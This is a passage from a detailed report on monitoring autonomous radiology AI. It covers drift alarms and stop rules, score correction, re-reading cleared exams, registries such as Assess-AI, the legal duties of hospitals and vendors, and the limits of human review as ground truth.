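The AI in the graph was a triage tool. Pausing a tool that only sorts the radiologists' worklist causes little disruption, but pausing an autonomous AI sends radiologists every exam it would have cleared. Venugopal and colleagues describe this difference as a spectrum of human roles, from closest oversight to loosest: in the loop, in a parallel loop, on the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. In common usage, a person in the loop approves each result, a person on the loop watches the system and can step in, and a person out of the loop does neither. The paper recommends having a person on the loop for high-stakes imaging. Autonomous reading has a person on the loop only if somebody acts on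 the alarms.

### Five checks, cheapest first

To check whether an alarm is real, staff should recount the exams behind it and look for an ordinary explanation, such as a holiday week with few patients. Waiting for another week of data helps little. If a fault has moved a scanner's normal-call rate by three standard errors, the next week's rate will still fall inside a three-standard-error limit half the time. A second week without an alarm is therefore only about twice as likely when nothing is wrong as when there is a fault of that size.

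*Is the data feed broken?* The hospital can compare the number of exams taken with the number the AI scored. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues saw the weekly runs of one MRI algorithm drop to zero after a change to the text label that routed images to it. Partial failures are harder to spot. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a study from Moscow, also counted exams in which the AI had analysed only one, two or three of the four standard images. It advised the developer to investigate when this happened in more than 10% of a month's exams. That limit is too lax for autonomous reading. A cancer may be visible only on the image that the AI skipped, so a radiologist should read every such exam.

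Image headers show when a scanner's software or settings changed, and rerunning the reference test set shows whether the AI itself changed. The first explanation staff find may be too broad. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. The team traced the failures to the large images and thin slices that those scanners often produce, and excluded only those images. It didn't notice the pattern until a yearly review because each failure had looked unique when staff reported it.

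If the vendor has updated the AI, the hospital can run both versions on the same exams. RCR describes such a check on a tool that measures lung nodules. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up in about 20% of patients.

*Did the patients change?* A difference in the patients may not be what caused the alarm. In *The silent trial* (2022), an AI that looks for obstructed kidneys in young children did much worse in shadow operation than in development. The new patients were younger (an average of 35 weeks old, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved its AUC only slightly. The images also looked different, which may have mattered more.

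*Has accuracy fallen?* To find out, radiologists have to read a sample of the exams that the AI has cleared since the change. The other checks can't answer this question, because a real change can set off an alarm and still be harmless, as the experiments by Badea and colleagues showed. Reading the sample is the slowest check, so it should start on the first day if the alarm is large.

### Stop rules and false alarms

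In 2026, the American College of Radiology advised practices to "define stop rules" for their AI. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI for tissue samples, recommends setting separate warning and stop thresholds and temporarily suspending the AI when safety is threatened. Neither source gives numerical thresholds.

A hospital should write its rule for responding to drift alarms before radiologists stop reading routine exams. When an alarm occurs, the hospital will have reasons to explain it away, because the AI saves work when it calls more exams normal, and stopping it would add work. The rule should state the measure, its limit, the exams affected, the action to take, who may stop the AI, and the conditions for restarting it.

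The limits depend on how many charts the hospital watches. Suppose it has 12 scanners and tracks five measures on each, such as the normal-call rate, the share of very low scores and the share of exams that failed to process. That makes 60 charts, or 3,120 weekly checks a year. A chart with limits at three standard errors gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks, so the hospital should expect

$$3{,}120 \times 0.0027 \approx 8$$

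false alarms a year. Testing each measure at the usual 5% level would produce three a week.

Widening the limits to 3.6 standard errors would cut false alarms to about one a year. It would also increase the average time to detect a shift of three standard errors from 2 weeks to 3.6 weeks. If the AI clears 1,000 exams a week across the 12 scanners, it would clear about 140 more exams from the faulty scanner before the alarm.

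Two measures on the same scanner would rarely cross the three-standard-error limits in the same week by chance. If the measures were independent, it would happen about once in 22 years across all 12 scanners. They come from the same exams, so in practice it will happen more often, but it is still much stronger evidence than a single breach. The hospital could therefore use a rule like this:

| Signal | Action |
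|---|---|
| One measure on one scanner is more than 3 standard errors from its baseline | Staff start the checks within a working day, and the AI keeps running |
| One measure is more than 3.6 away, or two measures on the same scanner are more than 3 away in the same week | Radiologists read that scanner's exams from the same day |
| Several scanners reach the second level in the same week | Radiologists read all exams, because the AI itself is the likely cause |

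### Choosing a repair

Returning the exams to radiologists is the right first response when the cause of the alarm is unknown, because it works whatever the cause. At one minute per exam, reading 1,000 more exams a week takes about 17 hours.

Moving the threshold helps when a change has shifted all the scores in the same direction. Lowering it sends more exams to radiologists, so it is safer to do in a hurry. Raising it lets the AI clear more exams and should wait until the hospital has tested the new value on enough known cancers. Neither change helps with a cancer that the AI scores near zero. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) endorses local threshold changes but recommends local recalibration only where it is supported and legal.

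*Rolling back* means returning to the previous software version, which may be difficult. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes an update to an AI that measures calcium in the heart's arteries at University Hospitals in Cleveland. The team compared the two versions on the same scans from 110 patients. In patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5, and 18 patients moved from moderate to minimal risk. The radiologists usually preferred the old version, though that was a subjective judgement. The team had to work out a return to the old version with the vendor. The new version found 8 of 10 known stents and the old one found none, so a rollback can also lose an improvement. A hospital that wants the option to roll back should put it in the contract.

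### Correcting the scores

A hospital can also leave the threshold alone and convert the new scores to the old scale. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, did this without any labels. Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron, the maker of Mia. If $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ is the share of recent exams from the changed scanner that score below *s*, and $F_{\text{ref}}$ is the same function for the baseline exams, the corrected score is

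$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(s)\big).$$

For example, suppose 60% of baseline exams scored below 0.10, and 60% of exams now score below 0.08 because of a scanner upgrade. The method changes a score of 0.08 to 0.10, so the old threshold works again.

Researchers trained an AI on British mammograms and tested it on three makes of machine that were not in the reference set. On one, correcting the AI's scores raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from about 1.30 to 1.65. On the other two, the sum stayed the same, but the correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. The correction needed only about 250 exams from the new machine. It can't improve the AUC because it doesn't change how the AI ranks the exams.

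The method assumes that disease is about as common as before. Suppose an AI flags 95% of diseased chest X-rays and 30% of healthy ones, and 20% of patients have disease. It flags 43% of exams and misses 100 diseased patients in every 10,000 patients. An epidemic then doubles the share of patients with disease to 40%. Without the correction, the AI flags 56% of exams and misses 200. The correction lowers the scores until the AI flags 43% again. If the scores of diseased and healthy exams each follow a bell curve, sensitivity falls to about 86%, and the AI misses about 550.

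The effect is much smaller in breast screening, where sensitivity would fall by less than half a percentage point if the cancer rate doubled from 0.7% to 1.4%. The more serious problem there is that the correction always returns the normal-call rate to its baseline. A chart of corrected scores would stay flat even if the AI had become worse at recognising cancer, so the hospital has to keep charting the raw scores.

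Roschewitz and colleagues advised against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggested waiting a few days so that staff can look for other causes. A test the group published in 2025 can help staff distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images.

### Re-reading exams the AI has already cleared

Repairing the AI protects only future patients. To find earlier misses, the hospital can do a look-back, re-reading exams that the AI cleared while it may have been faulty. The look-back starts with exams from when the fault began, which can be well before the alarm. In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm came five weeks after the scanner upgrade. If staff take another week to confirm the alarm and stop the AI, an AI that clears 1,000 exams a week will have cleared 6,000 since the upgrade. Re-reading them at one minute each would take 100 hours.

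The hospital can shorten the look-back by running the repaired AI on the stored images and having radiologists read only the exams it flags. In the earlier example of an upgrade that lowered all the scores, the AI cleared 7,500 of 10,000 mammograms instead of 6,000. With a correct threshold, it would flag 1,500 of the 7,500, including 8 of the 12 missed cancers. At that rate, a look-back of 6,000 exams would mean reading 1,200, which would take about 20 hours. The AI would have cleared the remaining exams even when working properly.

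This shortcut fails if the AI has stopped recognising a type of tumour, because the AI would clear the same exams again. In that case radiologists have to read all 6,000 exams, or use a different vendor's AI to choose which to read first.

Many hospitals won't have enough radiologists to pause their AI and re-read past exams. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites a forecast that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028 and an estimate that 330,000 X-rays are waiting more than 30 days for a report. A hospital that pauses its AI and spreads a full look-back over four weeks has 2,500 extra exams to read each week, or about 42 hours of work. Agencies and neighbouring hospitals can help when one scanner is at fault, but a faulty AI version affects every hospital using it at once, so those hospitals would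 all need extra readers in the same weeks. Before handover, each hospital should work out how many exams it could take back, because it can't follow a stop rule that needs more readers than it can find.

The readers also need recent practice with normal exams. The same paper warns that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may change what they consider normal, and suggests giving them a random share of the normal ones.

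Patients whose result changes on re-reading need a call and an appointment. The hospital can reasonably wait to contact the others if the re-reading takes a few days. If it takes weeks, the hospital should tell everyone affected and their doctors, because a woman who finds a lump may ignore it if she has a letter saying that her mammogram was normal.

The conversation will be easier if the original report stated that an AI had produced it, as the paper recommends. The paper also recommends telling patients who is responsible for their diagnosis, how the hospital handles discrepancies and how to get a radiologist's opinion. In an RCR survey it cites, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI, so a hospital that concealed a look-back would risk losing what little trust there is.

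RCR also tells British departments to report adverse incidents to the medicines and devices regulator themselves, whatever the vendor does. These include events that affected a patient's diagnosis, even if nobody was injured.

### Restarting the AI

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause before considering retraining and, where warranted, revalidating the system before reactivating it. After a scanner repair, revalidation can mean running the AI in shadow mode again. With 500 exams, the hospital can measure a normal-call rate of about 60% to within four or five percentage points. A scanner with 83 cleared exams a week, or about 138 exams in total, would need about three and a half weeks to reach 500.

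Those 500 exams provide little evidence about missed disease. The AI would clear about 300 of them, and finding no misses among those 300 would rule out only miss rates above about 100 per 10,000. The main reason to restart is therefore that staff have found the cause and tested the repair. If they never find the cause, radiologists should keep reading that scanner's exams until a large enough audit shows that the miss rate is acceptable. After any restart, the hospital should audit a larger share of that scanner's cleared exams for several months, because the repair may be incomplete.

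## Who is responsible for monitoring, and what registries can see

To act on a drift alarm, a hospital has to know when its scanners changed, have the AI's scores and be free to switch the AI off. It depends partly on the scanner maker, which decides what an upgrade does to the images, and on the AI vendor, which decides when to release a new version and which scores to show.

### The scanner maker's upgrade

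After the Aberdeen upgrade, Mia's recalls roughly tripled, although neither the scanner maker nor Kheiron had done anything it would ordinarily report as a fault. In live use, only the hospital would have known about both products.

In May 2026 the Council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter, a policy statement on good practice, for imaging AI that ACR wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The version that ACR put to its Council gives roles to eight groups, including physicians, medical physicists and lawyers, but not to scanner makers. AI vendors should supply release notes and warn customers before a new version goes live, but nobody has to warn the AI vendor about a new scanner version. The hospital's medical physicists should assess how hardware and protocol changes affect the AI, which they can do only if someone tells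 them about the changes.

A hospital can close much of this gap through its scanner and AI contracts. The scanner contract can require notice before any change to image processing. The AI contract can list the scanner models and software versions on which the vendor has tested the product, and require the AI to send exams from any other model or version to a radiologist. The image header usually records the scanner's model and software version, so the check can run automatically.

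| Who | What they should do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | Test the AI on the hospital's scanners, announce new versions, supply scores and version numbers | Notice of scanner upgrades, and patients' later diagnoses |
| Hospital or screening programme | Keep the baseline and charts, audit cleared exams, decide when to stop the AI | Details of how a new version was trained, and results from other hospitals |
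| Scanner maker | Keep the images good enough for radiologists, announce changes | Any clear duty to test other companies' AI |
| Regulator | Check the vendor's evidence, collect incident reports | Misses that nobody has noticed |
| Professional body | Set standards, accredit hospitals, pool their results | Human reports on AI-cleared exams |

Many hospitals are not yet doing the monitoring they are responsible for. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Others commonly compared AI results with radiologists' reports by hand. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has automated that comparison.

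### How Assess-AI works

ACR launched Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring imaging AI, in November 2024. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, it works like this:

1. A program on the hospital's own computers collects the AI's result, the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics and details of the exam, such as the scanner and its software version.
2. The hospital removes identifying details with tools that ACR provides, and can preview the data before sending it. The exam date is the only protected health information the registry requires.
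3. ACR adds a question to the report and sends both to a commercial language model. For a head scan, the question is whether the radiologist reports bleeding in the skull, and the model answers positive or negative.
4. The registry compares this answer with the AI's result. The two are either concordant (they agree) or discordant.

ACR calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated the exam. The answer can be wrong even when the radiologist was right, as the tests of language models on head scan reports showed.

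Concordance is the share of exams on which the AI and the report agree. If the reports are correct and *p*, *Se* and *Sp* are again the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, then

$$\text{concordance} = p\,Se + (1-p)\,Sp.$$

Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 head scans, 100 of them with bleeding, and its AI has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 95%. The AI's results match the reports on 93 + 1,805 scans, or 94.9%. If sensitivity falls to 73%, the AI misses 27 bleeds instead of 7, but concordance falls only to 93.9%, a drop of about two standard errors. A hospital should therefore separately review the scans that the AI called normal but the report called positive. The registry allows this because staff can download the discordant cases and match them to the original exams on the hospital's own computers.

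A dashboard updated monthly shows each hospital's concordance for one algorithm beside the national rate. ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes the national rate as a circle with a line for its 95% confidence interval, and the hospital's rate as a star. If the interval reflects only uncertainty in the national rate, as confidence intervals normally do, hospitals can easily misread it. With a national rate of 95% from 100,000 exams, the interval is about 94.9% to 95.1%. A hospital with 500 exams and an equally good AI would fall outside it about nine times in ten by chance.

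The benchmark also misses changes from an AI update that affects every hospital at once, because the national rate falls along with each hospital's own. Only the trend over time shows the change. According to ACR's *Assess-AI Will Help Ensure the Effective Performance of AI Technology* (2024), the benchmarks come from sites using "identical or similar products", so results from other products could also dilute the effect of a fault in one.

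According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, 26 health systems with 171 facilities were enrolled in ACR's newer registry in June 2026. Only four systems were fully live when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* appeared. Thousands of facilities take part in ACR's older registries, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. The fee for the newer registry ranges from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for those with more than 55 radiologists and 55 locations, plus $500 for practices registering with ACR's registries for the first time.

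### An exam with no report

Assess-AI depends on a radiologist's report. According to its user guide, an exam is complete only when the AI result, the image data and the report have all arrived, and hospitals should investigate any incomplete exams. If radiologists stopped reading routine exams, most of the incomplete ones would be exams the AI had cleared, and real failures in the data feed would be hard to spot among them.

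The invented screening programme from the first section shows how handover would affect concordance, although Assess-AI doesn't yet cover cancer on mammograms or normal chest X-rays. The 12 uses that ACR (2026) lists include brain bleeds, lung clots and breast density. Before handover, radiologists read all 10,000 exams and find every cancer. The AI and their reports agree on 76 cancers and 5,996 healthy exams, a concordance of 60.7%. After handover, there are two ways to count the 6,000 exams the AI clears.

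The registry could leave out unflagged exams. Concordance would then be 76 out of 4,000 flagged exams, or 1.9%. If a fault raised the number of missed cancers from 4 to 20, concordance would fall to 60 out of 3,984, or 1.5%. The only sign of the fault would be 16 fewer cancers among the flagged exams, a drop of less than two standard deviations.

The other, worse way is to include the reports that the AI itself wrote. These always agree with its results, so every cleared exam counts as concordant. If the AI misses 4 cancers, the agreement rate is 60.76%, from 76 detected cancers and 6,000 cleared exams. If it misses 20, the rate is still 60.76%, from 60 detected cancers and 6,016 cleared exams. Only false alarms can change the rate, so it would stay the same even if the AI missed every cancer.

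A milder version of this problem could arise while radiologists still read every exam. ACR plans to extend Assess-AI to software that drafts radiology reports, according to its *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. If a radiologist signs a draft with few changes, the final report isn't an independent check on the software that wrote the draft. The registry would need separate readings, made without the draft, for at least a sample of exams.

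### What a registry could do without reports

Registries still receive the AI's results and the scanner details for cleared exams, so they can compare normal-call rates across hospitals. This helps show whether a shift comes from the scanner or the patients, which is hard to tell from one hospital's data. If the normal-call rate jumps at ten hospitals, each in the week it installed the same scanner software, the software is almost certainly the cause. The registry could then warn hospitals that have not upgraded yet. The Aberdeen researchers used the same logic on five machines.

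A new AI version allows a similar comparison. Suppose half of the hospitals have installed it by January. If their normal-call rate has fallen by 5 points since autumn and the rate at the other hospitals has fallen by 3, winter illness probably explains 3 of the 5 points and the update the other 2. Fixed reference sets would still be needed to show whether the update made the AI better or worse.

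Luis and colleagues' monitoring service for British hospitals is a useful model here because it tracks input quality and the distribution of the AI's outputs, as well as the AI's agreement with radiologists. Only the agreement measure requires a radiologist's report. The service is also federated, so each hospital keeps its own data, which makes it easier for hospitals to take part.

Pooling audits would add the most. In the earlier example, detecting a doubling of the miss rate took about 15,600 audited mammograms. If all 171 facilities in Assess-AI cleared mammograms with the same AI, each would have to audit only about 91, which would take an hour and a half. The registry would need a common definition of a miss. It would also have to know whether the auditors knew the AI's result, and how each hospital chose its sample so that it could weight the results.

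Linking exams to cancer registries could supply later diagnoses, but it conflicts with Assess-AI's privacy protections. The central registry holds an exam date and no names, which isn't enough to match a woman to a cancer record. The hospital could do the matching on its own computers and send only the outcome. ACR is working on something similar. Its informatics leader, Tessa Cook, told the SIIM meeting in June 2026 that ACR wants to use electronic health records to get better reference standards for AI outputs. Those would help with cleared exams only if the registry looked for diagnoses made months or years after the scan, not just during the same visit.

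### The ACR–SIIM parameter and accreditation

The practice parameter asks each practice to set up a governance group with at least one imaging physician and to keep an inventory of its AI with version numbers, test results and drift checks. It also asks the practice to test each product on local images from a range of scanners and to agree beforehand what counts as acceptable performance. The practice should then monitor accuracy, calibration, drift and results in subgroups, and compare them with data from a registry such as Assess-AI.

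This is sound advice for AI that assists a radiologist, but much of it doesn't work for cleared exams. For example, practices are supposed to log how often physicians accept, reject or override the AI's output, but no physician does this when the AI reports an exam alone. The version put to the Council has specific stop rules only for children's exams, covering a large fall in accuracy, repeated routing errors, and a persistently high rate of overrides. Otherwise, practices decide who may take the AI offline and write their own criteria for withdrawing it. The parameter also defines drift as gradual, which wouldn't fit the overnight jumps in Aberdeen.

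The parameter recommends that only qualified users use imaging AI, meaning licensed physicians who could do the same work without the AI and can judge whether its output is right. It also advises against sending out or permanently storing AI results that a physician has not worked into the normal report. These recommendations are incompatible with autonomous reading, which the parameter never mentions. The parameter also holds practices and physicians responsible for the care they give with AI.

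The ACR describes its parameters as educational tools, not a legal standard of care, so a hospital that departed from this one would not automatically be negligent. But courts may take such documents into account. The parameter's preamble cites an Arizona case in which one judge, in a concurring opinion, called published guidelines useful for deciding what duty a doctor owed a patient.

Accreditation gives the advice more force. ACR launched its AI accreditation programme on 1 December 2026, and ten pilot sites will start in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme builds on the parameter and will assess governance, security, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. ACR's existing recognition scheme, ARCH-AI, relies on hospitals' own attestations. Radiology Business' *American College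 of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported that ACR expects to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation is established. The new programme evaluates how a hospital manages its AI, so accreditation will not certify that any particular AI is still accurate.

### What the law requires

In the United States, most legal duties begin only after somebody has noticed harm. FDA rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to their devices. Hospitals must report device-linked deaths and serious injuries. A cancer that the AI missed becomes reportable only when somebody connects it to the earlier exam.

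Federal mammography rules go further, but they also focus on positive results. Each facility must follow up its positive mammograms and calculate its recall rate, its cancer detection rate and the share of positive mammograms that lead to a cancer diagnosis. If the facility learns that a woman with a normal mammogram later developed breast cancer, it must review the earlier images, but it doesn't have to look for such cases. The rules also require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, which is a separate obstacle to autonomous reading.

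A vendor can get some updates approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the vendor will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It allows the vendor to retrain the AI when performance falls, but doesn't make the vendor responsible for noticing a fall at a particular hospital. Hospitals normally see only the public summary, so a hospital that wants to know how much drift would trigger retraining should ask the vendor and put the answer in the contract. The practice parameter calls for hospitals to record the scope of any such plan in their inventory.

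In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request did not create a duty to monitor.

European law puts more responsibility on the manufacturer. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system for as long as a product is in use. Those with class IIb products, such as ChestLink and Vara's triage, must also update a safety report at least once a year. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, such as a doubling of missed cancers, if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. But they can only calculate a trend from misses that hospitals find and report, and the regulation doesn't require hospitals to audit cleared exams.

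The EU's AI Act will require hospitals themselves to monitor high-risk AI and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the AI appears to present a risk, they will have to suspend its use and tell the vendor and the authorities. For AI in medical devices, these duties start in August 2028, like the Act's rule on feedback loops. Six months is far too short because interval cancer results can take years to arrive, and by then a hospital that had deleted its logs could not tell which version of the AI had cleared a woman's exam.

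In Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. Because the medical radiation rules still require a human to sign each report, no British hospital has yet had to decide who monitors exams that nobody reads. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) wants departments to put someone in charge of monitoring. If a hospital ever stops having people read some exams, that person will need access to the vendor's scores and to cancer records.

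### Making vendors support monitoring

In their Stanford policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't take sole responsibility for monitoring and that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable it as a condition of deployment. Under their proposal, a vendor with several products would make at least one core system responsible for safety standards across all of them. Their ensemble monitor is one way to provide performance monitoring, though its results on normal calls were weak when disease was rare.

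For autonomous reading, the useful part of the proposal is access. A hospital needs the score, threshold and version for every exam, and the ability to rerun stored exams on a new version before it goes live. The ACR–SIIM parameter encourages but does not require vendors to supply confidence scores where regulation allows. Without scores, a hospital can still chart its normal-call rate, but it can't see whether cancer scores are drifting towards the threshold or select exams just below it for audit.

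Vendors may object that this would expose trade secrets, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work. The objection is stronger for sharing training data or the network itself than for sharing scores. A competitor could in principle use a large set of scores to imitate a product, but a contract can forbid that, and an independent body could hold the data instead.

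The cost of monitoring depends on the task. Storing a score the software has already calculated is cheap. Building a separate monitoring algorithm is expensive, and small hospitals may not have the labelled exams to train one. Reading cleared exams is the most expensive task, taking about 260 hours for the 15,600-exam audit. But a programme that audits 5% of its cleared exams keeps 95% of the reading time it saved on them, so if it says it can't afford the audit, it has probably overestimated what the AI saves.

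Fang and colleagues suggest that an independent regulatory or certifying body may have to oversee the monitoring, and name ACR as a candidate because it already accredits imaging facilities. An outside body makes sense because a vendor that monitors its own product has a commercial reason to set loose alarm limits. ACR has an interest too, since it represents radiologists, whose work autonomous AI would partly replace. If it ran the monitoring scheme, publishing the alarm limits and audit data would let vendors and hospitals check that it was treating both sides fairly.

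## Whether human review is the only dependable ground truth

Nearly every check on an autonomous AI ends with a radiologist reading some of the exams it has cleared. Radiologists' organisations have an interest in that answer, so the reasoning behind it needs testing. It runs like this:

1. A hospital can't establish that an AI has become less accurate without labels that the AI didn't produce.
2. Later diagnoses arrive too late and cover few diseases.
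3. Other algorithms may make the same mistakes as the AI.
4. Radiologists therefore have to go on reading some cleared exams.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that radiologists can see what the AI misses.

### Why the labels have to come from elsewhere

If an AI stops recognising one type of tumour while the images and scores look much as before, no calculation on the images or scores can reveal the failure, so detecting it requires outside labels. Other kinds of drift do not always require such labels. Counting flagged exams would have exposed the jump in Aberdeen, and the image headers would have pointed to the upgrade, without any new diagnoses. A hospital could even act on such a jump without labels by returning the scanner's exams to radiologists.

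### Where a later diagnosis outranks any reader

For cancer, a biopsy or several years of follow-up is better evidence than a radiologist's opinion. *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* compared seven commercial AIs on 5,235 chest X-rays, using diagnoses confirmed by a Sheffield hospital's lung cancer team as the reference. Radiologists had reported a tumour in 59.7% of the patients whose cancer was visible in hindsight, or 43 of about 72. Seven chest specialists had written 91% of the reports. The most sensitive AI found 56 of the 72. If the hospital had graded that AI against the reports, at least 13 of the cancers it found would have counted as false alarms.

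In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, and had 22 readers working in pairs settle the cases that needed arbitration. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screen, and the next screen found the other 52. Without 39 months of follow-up, the record would have wrongly shown the other 80 overrulings as correct. The readers' decisions were often reasonable, though, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour position experts had marked.

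Later diagnoses are a slow check on the AI, because they can take years when nobody suspects cancer. A radiologist who questions a mammogram the AI cleared can have the patient biopsied within weeks. So for cancer, human reading is mainly a quick way to decide whom to test.

Many other findings never get a definitive test. A small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) may drain away, and an early pneumonia may clear up with antibiotics that a doctor prescribed anyway, so a normal X-ray a month later doesn't show whether the first one was read correctly. The only reference available for these findings is agreement among several experts, which can be weak. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, radiologists had an agreement score of only 0.52 on whether an exam showed a fracture, where 1 is perfect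 agreement. The score rose to 0.74 with the AI's help, but some of that rise may have come from radiologists deferring to the AI.

A group of readers still did much better than the AI when the two disagreed. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. Most of those 76 were fractures that the AI had missed.

Even when experts review the scans, the number of misses depends on how a finding is defined. In *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software*, radiologists had reported 54.7% of 150 unsuspected spine fractures on CT scans when a fracture was defined as a 20% loss of bone height. With a 25% cut-off, the share reported was 66.7%. At the 20% cut-off, the AI found 60 of the 68 unreported fractures. Radiologists may have noticed some of these and thought them too minor to report, so a routine report is a poor substitute for a review by a reader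 who is looking for the finding.

### Whether a second algorithm makes different mistakes

Engineers met this problem long before medical AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. When each version was run on a million tests, multiple versions failed on the same test far more often than expected by chance. One explanation is that some inputs are harder, so even programs with quite different designs fail on them.

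Mammography has a close equivalent. In *AI models for breast cancer detection in mammograms*, Martiniussen, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran two AIs on 129,434 exams from the Norwegian screening programme. One was a commercial product, Lunit Insight MMG, and the other was developed by the Norwegian Computing Center and trained on Norwegian mammograms. Each flagged the 3.2% of exams with its highest scores. Of the 741 cancers found at screening, the commercial AI flagged 611, the Norwegian one flagged 606, and both flagged 565. As a check on the commercial AI, the Norwegian one would therefore have caught 41 of the 130 cancers that the commercial AI did not flag.

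| | If the errors were independent | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the commercial AI missed | 130 | 130 |
| Of these, cancers that the Norwegian AI flagged | 106 | 41 |
| Cancers that both missed | 24 | 89 |

The Norwegian AI found 82% of all the cancers but only 32% of those that the commercial AI had missed. A formula in Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, expresses the loss as a number of independent algorithms. If *M* is the number of algorithms and ρ the average correlation between their failures, then

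$$\text{effective number} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

For the two mammography AIs, ρ is 0.60, so together they are worth 2/1.6, or 1.25 independent algorithms.

Choi and colleagues measured the same thing for networks that outline structures in medical images, such as polyps and brain tumours. They built the networks on 11 publicly available pretrained networks and counted the worst third of results as failures. Four networks with different starting points were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. The quality of results was much more strongly correlated across cases for networks that shared a starting point or came from the same release (0.87 to 0.96) than for other pairs (0.23 to 0.68). A hospital that buys a second AI as a check should therefore ask both vendors which pretrained network they began with. Networks with different origins may still make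 the same errors, because further training sometimes made them more alike.

Some results are more favourable to a second AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes a contest among 1,537 algorithms for detecting cancer on mammograms. The median algorithm had a sensitivity of 27.6%, and the best three combined reached 60.7%. Yan Chen, who led the analysis, was surprised by how often the best entries found different cancers. But combining the best ten raised sensitivity only to 67.8%, and all ten missed a 6 mm invasive tumour that was visible in both views.

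The seven chest X-ray AIs in Sheffield also disagreed a great deal, with an agreement score of 0.24 according to AuntMinnie. Their specificity ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, so most of the disagreement probably came from healthy patients whom some products flagged and others cleared. The low score therefore doesn't show that the products missed different cancers.

A hospital will struggle to test on its own whether a clinician's and an AI's errors are independent. In an example from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%, so both would be wrong in 0.71% if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting an AI if the true overlap is more than 1.2 times that figure. Even a pair with fully independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000.

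### Radiologists share some of the blind spots

Radiologists' errors also overlap with the AI's when both read the same image. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study, covered 454 women who developed cancer in the other breast. Radiologists had found 243 of the cancers on mammograms. The AI missed 183, and radiologists had caught only 38 of those (21%), compared with about 98 if the errors were independent. Doctors found many of the rest with ultrasound or other scans. Part of the overlap therefore comes from cancers that don't show on a mammogram, which no reader could detect from the image.

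AI is more likely to miss the cancers that radiologists find less suspicious. In a Norwegian study of 5,786 screen-detected cancers, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2025) found that 12.9% had been rated normal by one reader and only "probably benign" by the other. They also report that an AI that flagged 10% of exams found almost 98% of the cancers that both readers had thought suspicious, but 91% of those that only one reader had.

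Other evidence suggests that human errors differ from an AI's. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written case descriptions in which language models' errors were more like one another's than like doctors'. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, only 2 of 197 hip fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the AI. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that only the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that only people missed. That study had just 26 cases, all chosen because the AI and the readers disagreed, so it can't show how many errors they share.

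People get worse at reading exams when nearly all of them are normal. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures had one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect in mammography. Readers missed cancers in a set with 1% cancers that they found in a set with 50%. Cancers may make up closer to 0.06% of cleared mammograms, so auditors do better with a mixed list or one seeded with known cancers.

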